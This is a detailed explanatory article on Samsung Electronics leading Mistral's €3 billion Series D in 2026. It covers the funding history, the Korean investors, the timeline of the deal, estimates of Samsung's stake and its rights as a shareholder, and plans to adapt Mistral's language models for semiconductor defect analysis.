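# Samsung Electronics' lead investment in Mistral's €3 billion Series D

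## The two companies and how Samsung came to lead the round

Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of chips, phones and television sets, led a €3 billion investment in the French artificial intelligence company Mistral. Mistral trains AI models, sells them mainly to large companies and governments, and is building its own data centres. It announced the investment, which valued it at more than €21 billion, on 8 September 2026. On the same day the two companies signed a partnership under which Mistral will help Samsung develop AI models for designing and manufacturing chips. Samsung did not disclose how much of the €3 billion it had paid, or what share of Mistral it received.

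### Samsung Electronics

Samsung Electronics is the largest company in the Samsung group, a Korean conglomerate. Most people know it for consumer devices such as Galaxy phones, televisions and refrigerators. Its chip business is a separate unit, the Device Solutions (DS) Division, which makes memory chips to store data and logic chips to process it. The division also runs a foundry, which manufactures chips designed by other companies. The September agreement with Mistral concerns the DS Division.

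AI companies care about this division mainly because it makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data, so manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor, where a very wide connection carries far more data per second. Only three companies make HBM, and Samsung is one of them, as The Investor, a Korean business news site, noted in April 2026. Demand for HBM was a major reason Samsung's market value passed $1 trillion earlier in the year, according to The Next Web's *Samsung reportedly in talks to back Mistral at €20bn valuation*. By the summer, memory chips were in short supply worldwide, which gave anyone planning a data centre a reason to stay on good terms with memory manufacturers.

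### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and the other two came from Meta's Paris laboratory (SiliconANGLE, *French open-source AI model startup Mistral AI raises $640M at $6B valuation*, 2024). Mistral's flagship is Mistral Large, a large language model (a system that learns to read and write from huge quantities of text).

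Many of Mistral's models are open-weight, though it also sells proprietary ones. A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. While OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and let customers send questions over the internet, Mistral lets customers download the weights of its open models, run the models on their own machines and adjust them with their own data. A bank or a chipmaker can therefore use a model on-premises, without its data leaving its own sites. Mistral markets this as "sovereign AI", meaning AI whose data, models and computing stay under the control of the organisation or country that uses it.

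Mistral has built two further businesses around its models. In the first, it places its own engineers inside customers' teams, where they identify promising uses, connect the models to existing systems and tune them on the customer's data. Lepke, Braun and colleagues, who work for the Swedish investment firm EQT and wrote in praise of a company it had just backed, consider this the difference between a pilot project and a system that a business runs on. The second business is computing. The Investor reported that Mistral planned to open a data centre near Paris in the second quarter of 2026, with roughly 14,000 Nvidia processors and an initial 44 megawatts of power, and to reach 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. Its target for 2030 is up to a gigawatt. It borrowed $830 million for the first steps, according to Leprince-Ringuet (2026), in *Mistral in talks to raise at €20bn valuation,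 reports say*.

Mistral has more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus, HSBC and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and operates in 20 countries. Its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, that the company was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. Mistral is small compared with its American rivals. Landauro and Howcroft put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, about forty times Mistral's, and OpenAI's at $852 billion. The Next Web judged in July that Mistral's models still trailed those of both companies, and that the price investors were discussing owed more to Europe's wish for its own champion than to Mistral matching their performance.

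### The Series D

Young technology companies usually pay for growth by selling new shares to a small group of investors every year or so. The first sale is the seed round, and later rounds are labeled by letter, so a Series D is the fourth round after the seed. One investor, the lead, anchors the round and usually negotiates its price and terms. Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, dates the company's €105 million seed round to June 2023. Each of the four rounds since has been larger than the one before.

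| Round | Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | December 2023 | €385 million | about €2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed |
| Series B | June 2024 | €600 million | €5.8 billion | General Catalyst |
| Series C | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML |
| Series D | September 2026 | €3 billion | above €21 billion | Samsung Electronics |

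The €21 billion valuation is post-money, meaning that it includes the new cash. Subtracting the €3 billion gives a pre-money valuation of a little over €18 billion. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026), like much of the coverage, said that the valuation had nearly doubled in twelve months. It had, from €11.7 billion, but part of that rise is the new investors' money. If the whole €3 billion bought new shares, the existing shares rose in value from €11.7 billion to just over €18 billion, a gain of a bit more than half.

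Issuing new shares also dilutes existing shareholders, meaning that each holds a smaller percentage of the company. On the same assumption, someone who owned 10% of Mistral before the Series D and bought nothing in it would own about 8.6% afterwards. This is one reason existing shareholders often put in more money at each round.

Most of the firm facts about the round come from Mistral AI's own announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. It names Samsung Electronics as the lead investor, with PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. PSG Equity is an investment firm that first backed Mistral in the Series C, and the Scaleup Europe Fund is an EU-backed fund managed by EQT. Three other investors were new: the private equity firm Advent, funds and accounts managed by BlackRock, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg.

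Seventeen existing shareholders invested again. The venture and growth investors were Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, Eurazeo, General Catalyst, Headline, Index Ventures, Korelya Capital, Lightspeed and Phoenix Court's Solar fund. Those from the technology industry were ASML, Nvidia and Salesforce Ventures, and those from finance were Belfius, BNP Paribas, Carmignac and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. Hillspire, the family office of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, also invested. Mistral did not publish how much any of them paid.

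Bergqvist confirmed to Landauro and Howcroft that Microsoft, one of Mistral's most important commercial partners, did not take part in the Series D. In July Microsoft had agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, and it had invested €15 million in Mistral in early 2024.

Mistral calls the round the largest equity fundraising that any European technology company has ever completed. Orrick and EQT repeat the claim in almost the same words, but neither is an independent source, since Orrick advised on the deal and EQT manages a fund that invested in it. Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026) attributes the claim to Mistral. Landauro and Howcroft limit the record to privately owned firms, which excludes share sales by listed companies. The word "equity" also excludes loans. The Korea Herald limited the record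 to the years since Mistral's foundation in 2023, which looks like a misreading of the announcement.

Mistral put frontier research, meaning work on the most capable models, first among its uses for the money. It also listed computing capacity for training, other infrastructure, commercial growth and expansion abroad. It gave no amounts for any of these and did not mention buying chips from Samsung.

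### Korean shareholders before 2026

Korean money had reached Mistral two years earlier, in the Series B of June 2024. *French Mistral Valued at 33 Trillion* (Park, 2026) traced three routes, which differ considerably in how directly a Korean company owned a stake.

Hanwha Asset Management, the Hanwha conglomerate's fund manager, invested through a venture fund that its American subsidiary runs. It did not disclose the amount, but in the first half of 2026 Hanwha cited Mistral as part of its record in technology investing.

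Naver, which operates Korea's leading search engine, has a more indirect interest in Mistral. Korelya Capital, a French venture firm founded by former French culture minister Fleur Pellerin, bought Mistral shares through its K-Fund 2. Naver is the fund's anchor limited partner, meaning that it supplied a large part of the money, while Korelya chooses the investments and holds the shares. Bpifrance, European insurers and wealthy families' offices also invested in the fund, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Ex-French minister and head of Korelya Capital bets in growth of K-software*. Park mentions that Naver gave Korelya €100 million in 2016, together with its affiliate LINE, and another €100 million in 2017. Those sums match the €200 million that Maeil Business Newspaper gives for Korelya's first fund, so we can infer little from them about Naver's interest in K-Fund 2.

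Naver's connection is also commercial. Its cloud subsidiary now offers Mistral's models to Korean factories for tasks such as spotting quality defects as they occur, according to Mistral AI's *NAVER Cloud accelerates manufacturing AI with Mistral*. Zum, a Korean news portal, carried a report that during the investment talks Mistral had thought highly of Naver's success in defending its home search market.

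The third investor was Samsung's own venture capital arm, Samsung Venture Investment Corporation. Press accounts from 2026 appear to conflict on this point. Landauro and Howcroft wrote that Samsung Electronics was investing in Mistral for the first time, whereas The Decoder's *Samsung deepens its AI empire with a potential billion-euro stake* had reported in July that Samsung had already invested through its venture arm in 2024. Records from 2024 support The Decoder. MergerLinks (2024), a database of company deals, lists Samsung Venture Investment Corporation among the Series B investors, with Hanwha Asset Management and Korelya, and includes a statement by Mensch. SiliconANGLE and Asia Business Daily's *'European OpenAI' Raises 900 Billion Won... Samsung and Nvidia Also Invest* also named it at the time. These accounts may all come from one list from Mistral, but Mistral was in a position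 to know who its shareholders were.

Both statements can be true, because Samsung Venture Investment and Samsung Electronics are separate companies within the Samsung group. The group had limited exposure to Mistral through the venture arm from 2024, before Samsung Electronics became a shareholder in its own name in 2026. The size of the venture arm's investment is not public.

Neither Samsung Venture Investment nor Hanwha is on Mistral's list of existing investors who took part in the Series D. Their absence is weak evidence about whether they still hold shares, since the list covers only those who bought more. Cisco, IBM and ServiceNow, which also invested in 2024, are missing too. Korelya is the only returning investor with Korean backing.

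Mistral's early shareholders have done well on paper, though slightly less well than the headlines suggest. Park said the company's valuation had risen about fourfold since the Series B, but €21 billion is 3.6 times the Series B valuation of €5.8 billion. Part of that increase is cash from later investors. Excluding it, a share bought in 2024 was worth somewhat more than 2.5 times its purchase price, assuming that all three valuations are post-money and that each round consisted only of new shares.

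### From Hwaseong to the Élysée

The publicly known contacts that led to the Series D began with a state visit to Seoul by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in early April 2026. Mensch was part of the business delegation that travelled with him. On 2 April, Mensch and other Mistral executives went to Samsung's chip campus at Hwaseong, south of Seoul, and met Jun Young-hyun, the vice chairman who heads the DS Division.

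The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector* (2026) and The Investor both reported the meeting on Sunday 5 April, citing unnamed industry sources for what was discussed. According to both reports, Mistral wanted a reliable supply of memory for its data centres during a shortage. Each quoted an industry official who compared the visit with a recent trip to Samsung by Lisa Su, the head of the American chip designer AMD. The quotes are similar enough that they may come from the same person. The official was also partly guessing, saying only that Mistral "appears" to be seeking a stable supply. The visit is therefore well attested, but there is weaker evidence for the memory talks.

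On Friday 3 April, President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea gave a lunch for Macron at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office. Mensch sat next to Lee Jae-yong, the chairman of Samsung Electronics, and press photographs show them talking. *A 33-Year-Old Startup Founder Next to Lee Jae-yong*, a column in BizHankook, inferred that the French side had asked for this seating, since Korean custom would have put the head of a much older and larger company in Mensch's place. The column cited no one involved in the planning. That afternoon, at his request, Mensch met the South Korean government's National AI Strategy Committee, which said afterwards that the two sides agreed on the importance of sovereign AI.

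None of the April reports mentioned a new investment by Samsung, though The Investor and BizHankook listed Samsung among Mistral's backers in 2024. Bloomberg first reported the fundraising in June, saying Mistral was in early talks to raise €3 billion at a valuation of around €20 billion. Leprince-Ringuet relayed Bloomberg's report on 12 June without mentioning Samsung. Mistral declined to comment.

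On 22 July, the Financial Times reported that Samsung was in talks to invest in Mistral. According to Reuters' *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation*, the newspaper's sources said the investment would be hundreds of millions of euros and could reach about €1 billion. The Next Web attributed only the first figure to the Financial Times and suggested that other outlets had rounded it up to the second, but Reuters attributes both to the original report. Either way, €1 billion was an amount under discussion in July, and the Financial Times cautioned that the terms could still change.

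*Samsung in talks to back Mistral's Series D, say reports* (Leprince-Ringuet, 2026) cites a source with direct knowledge who independently confirmed that Samsung was in talks to join the round. The article does not report that the source confirmed a sum. Mistral again declined to comment, and Samsung did not immediately reply. By then, EQT was negotiating to lead or co-lead the round on behalf of the Scaleup Europe Fund. It is not public when or why the lead went to Samsung.

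The last step took place in Paris, during a return visit by President Lee. Mistral announced the round first, and Stanciuc's article on it was online shortly after eight in the morning, Paris time, on 8 September. Later that day, after the two presidents had held their summit at the Élysée Palace, Samsung and Mistral signed what *Samsung Electronics-Mistral AI Investment Agreement Signed on Occasion of Lee-Macron Summit* (Choi, 2026) describes as an investment agreement. According to *Samsung Leads 4.7 Trillion Won Investment in French AI Firm Mistral* (Han, 2026), Mensch exchanged the documents with Lee Jong-myung, an executive vice president of Samsung Electronics, while both presidents and Samsung's chairman looked on. The size of the round, the valuation and Samsung's role had been public since that morning, so the ceremony can have settled little about the price.

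Han's article describes the partnership as sudden and timed for the summit. That may be true of the technical agreement, which the press had not predicted, but newspapers had been reporting on the investment for seven weeks. The presidential office in Seoul told reporters it expected the deal to speed up high-technology cooperation between the two countries.

In its own statement that night, 9 September in Korea, Samsung (2026) confirmed that it had led the Series D and had secured "a strategic equity stake to support long-term technology collaboration". A strategic investor is an operating company that buys shares partly for business or technology ties, rather than only for a financial return. Samsung described only ties in which its chip operations would use Mistral's models, with the aim of speeding up development and improving yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. It mentioned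 memory, the subject of the reported talks in April, only as one of the products that the new AI tools should help it make. Neither company announced a supply contract.

Korean press reports say that talks about memory chips led to Samsung's investment. The fullest account is Kwon (2026), *삼성, ‘유럽의 오픈AI’에 베팅…미스트랄 4.7조 투자판 주도*, which traces events from Hwaseong through the July reports to the Series D and says Samsung will likely benefit through future sales of memory and foundry services. The order of events is consistent with this account, but neither company has said when they first discussed an investment or which of them proposed it, and Mistral was evidently sounding out several investors by June.

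Kwon also reported that Samsung had not disclosed how much it invested or what percentage it holds. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics, Mistral AI Form Strategic Partnership to Build Semiconductor-Specialized AI* (2026) shows that the Korean version of Samsung's statement called the equity investment "large-scale", a description absent from the English version, but gave no number.

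## What a lead investor is and how large Samsung's stake can be

In September 2026, Samsung did not disclose the size of its stake, but the round's size and valuation are public and cap the stake at about 14%. Press reports from July suggest a much smaller stake of roughly 1% to 5%. Samsung would then probably own less of Mistral than ASML, which led the previous round.

### What the lead investor does

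Shares in a private company have no market price, so an investor, normally the lead, has to agree one with the company before a round can go ahead. The lead examines the company's accounts, contracts and technology, then negotiates a term sheet, a short document that sets the price per share, the size of the round and the rights that come with the new shares. Those rights usually include regular financial information, the chance to buy shares in later rounds, and priority over ordinary shareholders if the company fails or is sold cheaply. Other investors then decide whether to join on much the same terms. They rely partly on the lead's investigation, which is one reason young companies like to have a well-known lead.

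The lead investor often pays more than anyone else, but no rule requires it to. Samsung called its purchase a "lead investment", and Mistral AI named PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. Nobody has published how the three divided their investment, so one of the co-leads could have paid more than Samsung, though the sums that newspapers reported in July make this unlikely.

It is also unclear how much influence Samsung had on the price. Mistral was reportedly discussing a valuation of around €20 billion in June, weeks before any newspaper connected Samsung with the round. Samsung may have been negotiating privately by then, but it may equally have accepted a price Mistral had already tested on other investors.

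An investor can pay the most in a round without becoming the largest shareholder, because the founders and earlier investors keep their existing shares. The Series D investors together bought at most a seventh of Mistral, so the shares Samsung bought in September carry at most a seventh of the votes, assuming one vote per share. That is not enough to control Mistral. Samsung would need a majority of the votes, or a contract giving it more power than its shares do.

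### Where Samsung's figure should appear

장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] ASML 이어 삼성도 베팅…'프랑스 AI' 미스트랄, 반도체 핵심 파트너로 급부상*, reported on the afternoon of 8 September, a few hours after Mistral's announcement, that Samsung was expected to explain its position later that day. Samsung's explanation did not include a number, according to MLex's *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking* (2026) and 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 미스트랄 4.7조 투자 주도…'AI 동맹' 확대*.

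Some Korean headlines are easy to misread as giving the size of Samsung's own investment. The headline on Han's article describes Samsung as leading a "4.7 Trillion Won Investment", which is the full €3 billion converted to won. Kwon explicitly warned readers that this figure was for the whole round, not Samsung's part of it.

Samsung probably did not have to disclose the amount immediately. The Korea Exchange generally requires a large listed company to announce a purchase of another company's shares only when the price is at least 2.5% of the buyer's equity (its assets minus its debts). Samsung's equity was about 400 trillion won at the end of 2024, so the threshold is around 10 trillion won, more than twice the entire Series D.

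The first periodic report that could contain a figure for Mistral covers the third quarter of 2026. Samsung filed it in Korea on 16 November and released the English version, *2026 3Q Interim Business Report* (2026), at the end of the month through a stock exchange notice that contains only a link. Mistral is a small item for Samsung. According to *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 시설투자 57조…93% 반도체에 집행* (이, 2026), the Korean filing put Samsung's capital spending for the first nine months of the year at 57 trillion won, 93% of it on chips. An investment of €1 billion, or nearly 1.6 trillion won, would equal less than 3% of that. Companies often combine holdings of this size into one line in their quarterly accounts.

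Samsung's annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027, is a better place to look. Korean annual reports include a table of the company's shareholdings in other businesses, with the purchase cost, percentage held and current book value of each. Mistral should be listed there by name.

A French filing could also show how large Samsung's stake is. When a French company issues new shares, it must file the change in its capital with the commercial court registry, where anyone can obtain the documents. These give the number of new shares and their price. If the company has reserved the shares for particular investors, the shareholders' resolution often names them and states how many each may buy. France's register of beneficial owners won't help, because it covers only people who hold more than 25% of a company or control it in some other way, and France closed it to the general public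 in July 2024.

### Working out the possible stake

Without a figure from one of these filings, the stake can only be estimated from the size of the round. The formula is simple:

stake = amount invested ÷ post-money valuation

Dividing the amount invested by the post-money valuation gives the investor's fraction of the company. The amount invested is the share price multiplied by the number of shares bought, and the post-money valuation is the same price multiplied by the total number of shares after the round, so the price cancels.

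The investors in this round together bought at most 3/21 of Mistral, or 14.3%. Samsung's stake must be smaller than this, since 22 other named investors took part.

The lower limit is less certain because it depends on Samsung having paid the most and on Mistral having named every investor. If the 23 named investors had split the round equally, each would have paid about €130 million for a stake of about 0.6%. On those assumptions, Samsung invested at least that much, and almost certainly more, because an equal split would mean that a Belgian bank and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg each invested as much as Samsung.

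Between these limits, the only evidence about the amount is the Financial Times report of 22 July, which gave a range from hundreds of millions of euros to about €1 billion. Telecompaper's *Samsung eyes EUR 1 bln investment in French generative AI company Mistral* gave only the €1 billion figure, while 장 and Kwon described it as the maximum. The Financial Times' sources did not set a maximum in the version Reuters relayed, so €1 billion is better understood as the highest sum reported than as a limit on what Samsung could pay.

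| If Samsung paid | Share of the round | Stake at a €21 billion valuation | Stake at a €22 billion valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| €130 million (the average) | 4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| €200 million (the least that "hundreds of millions" can mean) | 7% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| €500 million | 17% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| €1 billion (the highest reported sum) | 33% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| €2.3 billion (about the share of the round that ASML paid in 2025) | 77% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
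| €3 billion (the whole round) | 100% | 14.3% | 13.6% |

The last column is there because Mistral said only that its valuation was "more than" €21 billion, and at a higher valuation the same money buys a smaller percentage. The effect is small, since Mistral would presumably have announced €22 billion if its valuation had reached that figure.

A stake of 1% to 5% fits the July reports. The upper half of that range seems more likely to me because Samsung ended up leading the round and its Korean statement called the investment large-scale. Neither is strong evidence, and a company can call almost any sum large in a press release.

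Samsung's percentage also depends on whether share options are counted. Young companies give employees options to buy shares later at a fixed price, and investors usually count these shares when they agree a valuation. Samsung's "fully diluted" percentage, which includes them, would be somewhat lower than its percentage of existing shares. If, for example, options made up a tenth of Mistral's fully diluted total, a €1 billion investment would give Samsung 4.8% on a fully diluted basis and 5.3% of existing shares. The second figure would fall towards the first as employees used their options.

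The Samsung group may also own older shares through its venture arm, Samsung Venture Investment, which invested in Mistral's Series B in June 2024. Investors in that round bought about 10% of Mistral at most, and there were many of them, so Samsung Venture Investment's part was probably small. The Series C and Series D each reduced existing percentages by about a seventh, so a holder who had 1% after the Series B and bought nothing more would now have about 0.73%. These shares would add to the group's interest in Mistral but not to the stake that Samsung Electronics bought in September.

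### ASML's investment a year earlier

ASML, whose machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, disclosed much more about its investment when it led the Series C in September 2025. It paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral, according to 장, and also signed a long-term cooperation agreement. That stake is consistent with the post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, of which €1.3 billion is 11.1%. ASML supplied about three-quarters of the €1.7 billion raised, and press reports at the time described it as Mistral's largest shareholder.

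The Series D then diluted ASML's stake from 11.1% to 9.5%, which is 11.1% multiplied by the ratio of the pre-money to the post-money valuation, about 18/21. Even so, the shares ASML had bought for €1.3 billion were worth about €2 billion at the Series D price.

ASML also bought shares in the Series D, so its stake is now above 9.5%, though perhaps only slightly. The number of shares it bought is not public. To return to 11.1%, it would have had to buy 11.1% of the new shares for about €333 million.

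Samsung would have had to invest about €2 billion to match the stake in Mistral that ASML held before its new purchase. That is two-thirds of the round and twice the highest sum reported in July. If Samsung invested €1 billion, it owns about half as much as ASML does. Both companies have been Mistral's lead investor, but ASML probably has considerably more weight among its shareholders.

ASML also announced in 2025 that its investment came with a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, would fill. It described the role as advisory and said that it concerned Mistral's future strategy and technology decisions. ASML paid for three-quarters of the round and became Mistral's largest shareholder, but it did not announce any power to block the company's decisions.

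### Samsung's rights as a shareholder

Mistral and Samsung have not announced any comparable role for Samsung. In its account of the round, Mistral does not mention a board seat, an observer or a veto for any of the 23 investors.

A board member votes on the company's major decisions and usually has a legal duty to act in the company's interest, regardless of who nominated them. An observer attends board meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote. A veto lets its holders block particular actions, such as a sale of the company or the creation of shares that rank ahead of theirs, but gives them no say over daily business.

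Samsung could have any of these without the public knowing. Investors in private companies normally write their rights into a confidential shareholders' agreement, and neither side published the terms of the investment agreement they exchanged at the Élysée. However, ASML publicised its committee seat when it invested, so Samsung's silence is modest evidence that it did not receive a similar seat.

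Mistral might also have had practical reasons not to give Samsung a board seat. Samsung hoped to supply some of Mistral's chips, and its representative could learn which chips Mistral planned to buy, from whom and at what price. Samsung had also bought shares in Anthropic, one of Mistral's main competitors, in May, as 박 mentioned. A company can handle such conflicts by asking the representative to leave the room for certain subjects, but the seat loses much of its value if this happens often.

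A veto would be less awkward. In venture investments, a veto often belongs to a whole class of shares, whose holders vote on whether to use it. If Mistral created a separate class for the Series D and Samsung paid €1 billion, Samsung would have about a third of the votes in that class while owning less than 5% of the company. It could then have considerable influence over the few decisions that needed the class's consent. Mistral's articles of association, which are public in France, would show whether it organised its shares this way.

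Without special rights, Samsung depends on the protections French law gives every minority shareholder. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a form French start-ups favour because the law leaves most governance to the company's own articles of association. The law reserves certain decisions for the shareholders collectively, including capital increases, mergers and the approval of the annual accounts. Samsung can vote on these, but the articles set the required majority, and a holder of a few percent will rarely decide the result.

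Shareholders who together own at least 5% of a French company's capital, a threshold Samsung may be close to, can put written questions to management about a particular transaction. If they do not receive a satisfactory answer, they can ask a court to appoint an expert to investigate. Samsung would have reached 5% on its own by investing about €1.05 billion, or slightly less if Mistral has many unused share options. With a smaller stake, it would need another shareholder to join it, which should not be difficult among so many investors. Samsung would be unlikely to start with a lawsuit, though, because it has just signed a technology partnership with Mistral.

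An unhappy investor can also sell its shares, but this is harder in a private company than in a listed one. Private companies usually restrict who may buy their shares and give existing holders the first chance to buy. Samsung might have to wait for a later round, a sale of the whole company or a stock market listing. Until then, its percentage will fall each time Mistral issues shares, unless Samsung buys more. Another round of the same proportions would reduce a 4.8% stake to 4.1%.

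Samsung's accounts may eventually indicate whether it has influence over Mistral. Under the Korean version of international accounting standards, which Samsung follows, an investor with less than 20% of a company normally treats the holding as a financial asset. If the investor has "significant influence" over the company, however, it must treat the company as an associate and record its share of the profits and losses. A board seat is one of the usual signs of such influence. Since the Series D alone cannot have given Samsung 20%, listing Mistral as an associate would suggest that Samsung had obtained rights beyond those of an ordinary shareholder.

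Samsung's strongest influence over Mistral may come from their work together rather than from the shareholders' agreement. Mistral wants to sell AI to manufacturers, and Samsung's chip division is one of the most demanding customers it could have. Samsung doesn't need a board seat or other shareholders' consent to expand its work with Mistral, reduce it or let it lapse.

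## AI models for designing and making Samsung's chips

Samsung and Mistral plan to train AI models on the DS Division's own data and run them on computers inside Samsung's sites. They hope to raise yield by finding the causes of defects sooner and running equipment better. The closest published studies give some support to the hope of finding causes sooner, but none measured yield in a working plant.

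### What the two companies agreed

Samsung will use Mistral's software and services, including Mistral Large, across its chip operations. Its English statement lists defect detection and equipment optimisation. The Korean version, as Financial News reported it, lists data analysis, defect prediction and process optimisation, which Samsung will introduce in stages. Defect detection finds faults already on a wafer, while defect prediction uses machine readings to estimate whether a wafer will turn out badly, ideally early enough to adjust the machine or stop spending money on that wafer. Prediction is more useful but harder, because many wafers with slightly odd readings turn out fine.

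The Korean version is also broader. According to Han, the companies will jointly build AI platforms and operational systems for the chip business as well as the models, extend the work to memory, foundry and logic chips, and eventually connect Samsung's customers and partners to it. The DS Division has been hiring for this kind of work. 박 mentioned two recent recruits, a specialist in deep learning and computer vision and a senior data engineer.

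Neither version gives a price, a start date or a deadline. Samsung did not say which Mistral Large model it will use, or whether Mistral may do the same work for SK Hynix and Micron, its two rivals in HBM. It also did not say who will own the finished models. Ownership matters because the weights of a model trained on Samsung's records contain some of Samsung's know-how. Samsung would presumably refuse to let Mistral take those weights. But Mistral's engineers will learn which methods work in a chip plant, and a contract cannot easily stop them from using that experience elsewhere.

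Hours before Samsung's statement, an industry official told 장 that Samsung probably wanted to build up its own staff and bring the technology in-house rather than just use Mistral's product. The plan to develop the models jointly fits that prediction.

### How to adapt a general model to a chip plant

The companies have not described their method, but the usual steps are well known. *ChipLingo* (2026) lists most of them in its summary of ChipNeMo, a 2023 project in which Nvidia adapted language models to chip design.

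Samsung would start by copying the model's weights to its own servers. Mistral Large 3, which Mistral released in December 2025, has 675 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 675 gigabytes, which fits in the combined memory of one server with eight large AI processors. Running the model for thousands of engineers would require many such servers, and training would require more.

The next step is further training on internal documents such as manuals, process reports and machine logs. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

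loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token *t*, given all the tokens before it)

T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the abbreviations, machine names and sequences of events that appear often in Samsung's records. Engineers can also add common technical terms to the model's vocabulary, so that each takes one token instead of several.

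Further training gives the model knowledge of the field but does not teach it to answer an engineer's question in a useful form. For that, engineers fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers. Changing every weight is expensive, so many teams use low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original matrix of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many, and training changes only those.

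Fine-tuning can fail if there are too few examples. In *SemiFA*, Kaushik (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model that reads images and text, using 790 defect images with written explanations. The model memorised the examples within one pass through the data, then produced malformed reports on images it had not seen. Kaushik estimated that at least 5,000 examples were necessary. Samsung certainly has more defect images than that, but it may have far fewer with a reliable written account of the cause.

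Some information changes too often for training to keep up, such as recipes, the settings engineers choose for each process step. Retrieval solves this by keeping the documents outside the model. Software splits them into short passages and gives the model the ones that best match a question. Samsung can also check whether an employee has permission to see a document before the model receives it, which is much harder once the content is in the model's weights.

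Giving a language model more retrieved text does not always improve its answers. *FAB-Bench* (Qian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions about chip manufacturing, with between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens of source material. With the longest source material, some answers got worse. The paper attributes this mainly to the models spreading their attention over too much text.

The last step is to connect the language model to other software, such as image classifiers, databases of sensor readings and programs that check its suggestions. The checks are essential because, according to *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), language models write fluent process plans that include steps that the plant's tools cannot carry out or that expose the wafer to too much heat. The paper recommends pairing the language model with a separate program that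 enforces the physical limits.

### From a faulty wafer to a proposed cause

Chip plants used AI long before language models. Image classifiers sort defective wafers by the pattern of the damage, and statistical models monitor sensor readings for drift. Some specialised models also trace the causes of defects. Idé and Miyaguchi (2025) developed one at IBM and demonstrated it on real wafer histories in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis*. In essence, it estimates the best result a wafer could still reach after each process step, and attributes defects to the steps that made that result worse.

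A language model can combine the output of the specialised models with information that exists only as text, such as alarm messages, maintenance notes and old failure reports. It can then write an explanation that an engineer can question.

For one test case, Kaushik used a real or realistic wafer map but made up the equipment records, because chipmakers do not publish theirs.

An inspection maps the wafer and shows the failed chips in a ring, between 60% and 75% of the way from the centre to the edge. An image model converts the map into 768 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to label it a "ring pattern" with 79% confidence. So far the system has used only specialised models. It then fetches recent alarms for the machines involved and finds one from an etching step, which uses a plasma to remove material from the wafer. The alarm concerned the electrical power that drives the plasma.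 The system also looks up the five past cases whose 768 numbers are most similar.

The language model receives all of this and writes a ranked list of possible causes. The top-ranked cause was a fault in an earlier coating step. When a machine spins a wafer to spread light-sensitive resist over it, a thick bead of resist collects at the rim, and a nozzle normally dissolves the bead with solvent. The model's output suggested that the bead removal had failed, also cited the etching alarm, and recommended checking the nozzle and cleaning the solvent line.

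The explanation reads well but is doubtful. On a standard 300 mm wafer, the bead forms within a few millimetres of the edge, about 150 mm from the centre, but this ring would lie 90 to 112 mm from the centre. Uneven etching, which the alarm pointed to, seems to fit better. An engineer could test the two explanations by comparing wafers from the suspect etching chamber with wafers from another. Chip plants already make such comparisons with ordinary statistics. The language model would help by quickly suggesting which comparisons to make, but a wrong first suggestion could waste hours of work on the wrong machine.

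Kaushik's system wrote a report in 48 seconds, compared with several hours for an expert who already has the images. Its classifier was right on 129 of 140 wafer maps, but 5 of the 14 maps it labelled as free of defects had a defect. Kaushik also tested which information improved the language model's explanations, on five cases scored by another AI model. Explanations written from the image description alone scored 2.74 out of 5. Adding past cases raised the score to 3.33, adding machine records instead raised it to 3.73, and adding both raised it to 3.60. Five cases are too few to rank the last three, but the results suggest that a model needs the plant's own data to write specific explanations.

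### Measured results in manufacturing

*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes the closest precedent for Samsung's plan, an assistant built for the German chipmaker Infineon and run on the company's internal cloud. It could search past failure reports and Infineon's internal wiki, and call an image model that finds air pockets in chip packaging. One of the language models the researchers tested was Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that Mistral released in 2023.

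Dobrovsky and colleagues put 15 questions to many versions of the assistant, in more than 2,000 runs. The best version used Mixtral and scored 3.6 out of 5 on average, while most versions scored between 2 and 3. Mixtral also graded each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, so the scores are only a rough guide. In early experiments, the researchers found that the clarity of a question and whether the databases contained the answer mattered more than the assistant's design. Current models are much stronger than Mixtral, but they still cannot retrieve information that is missing from the databases.

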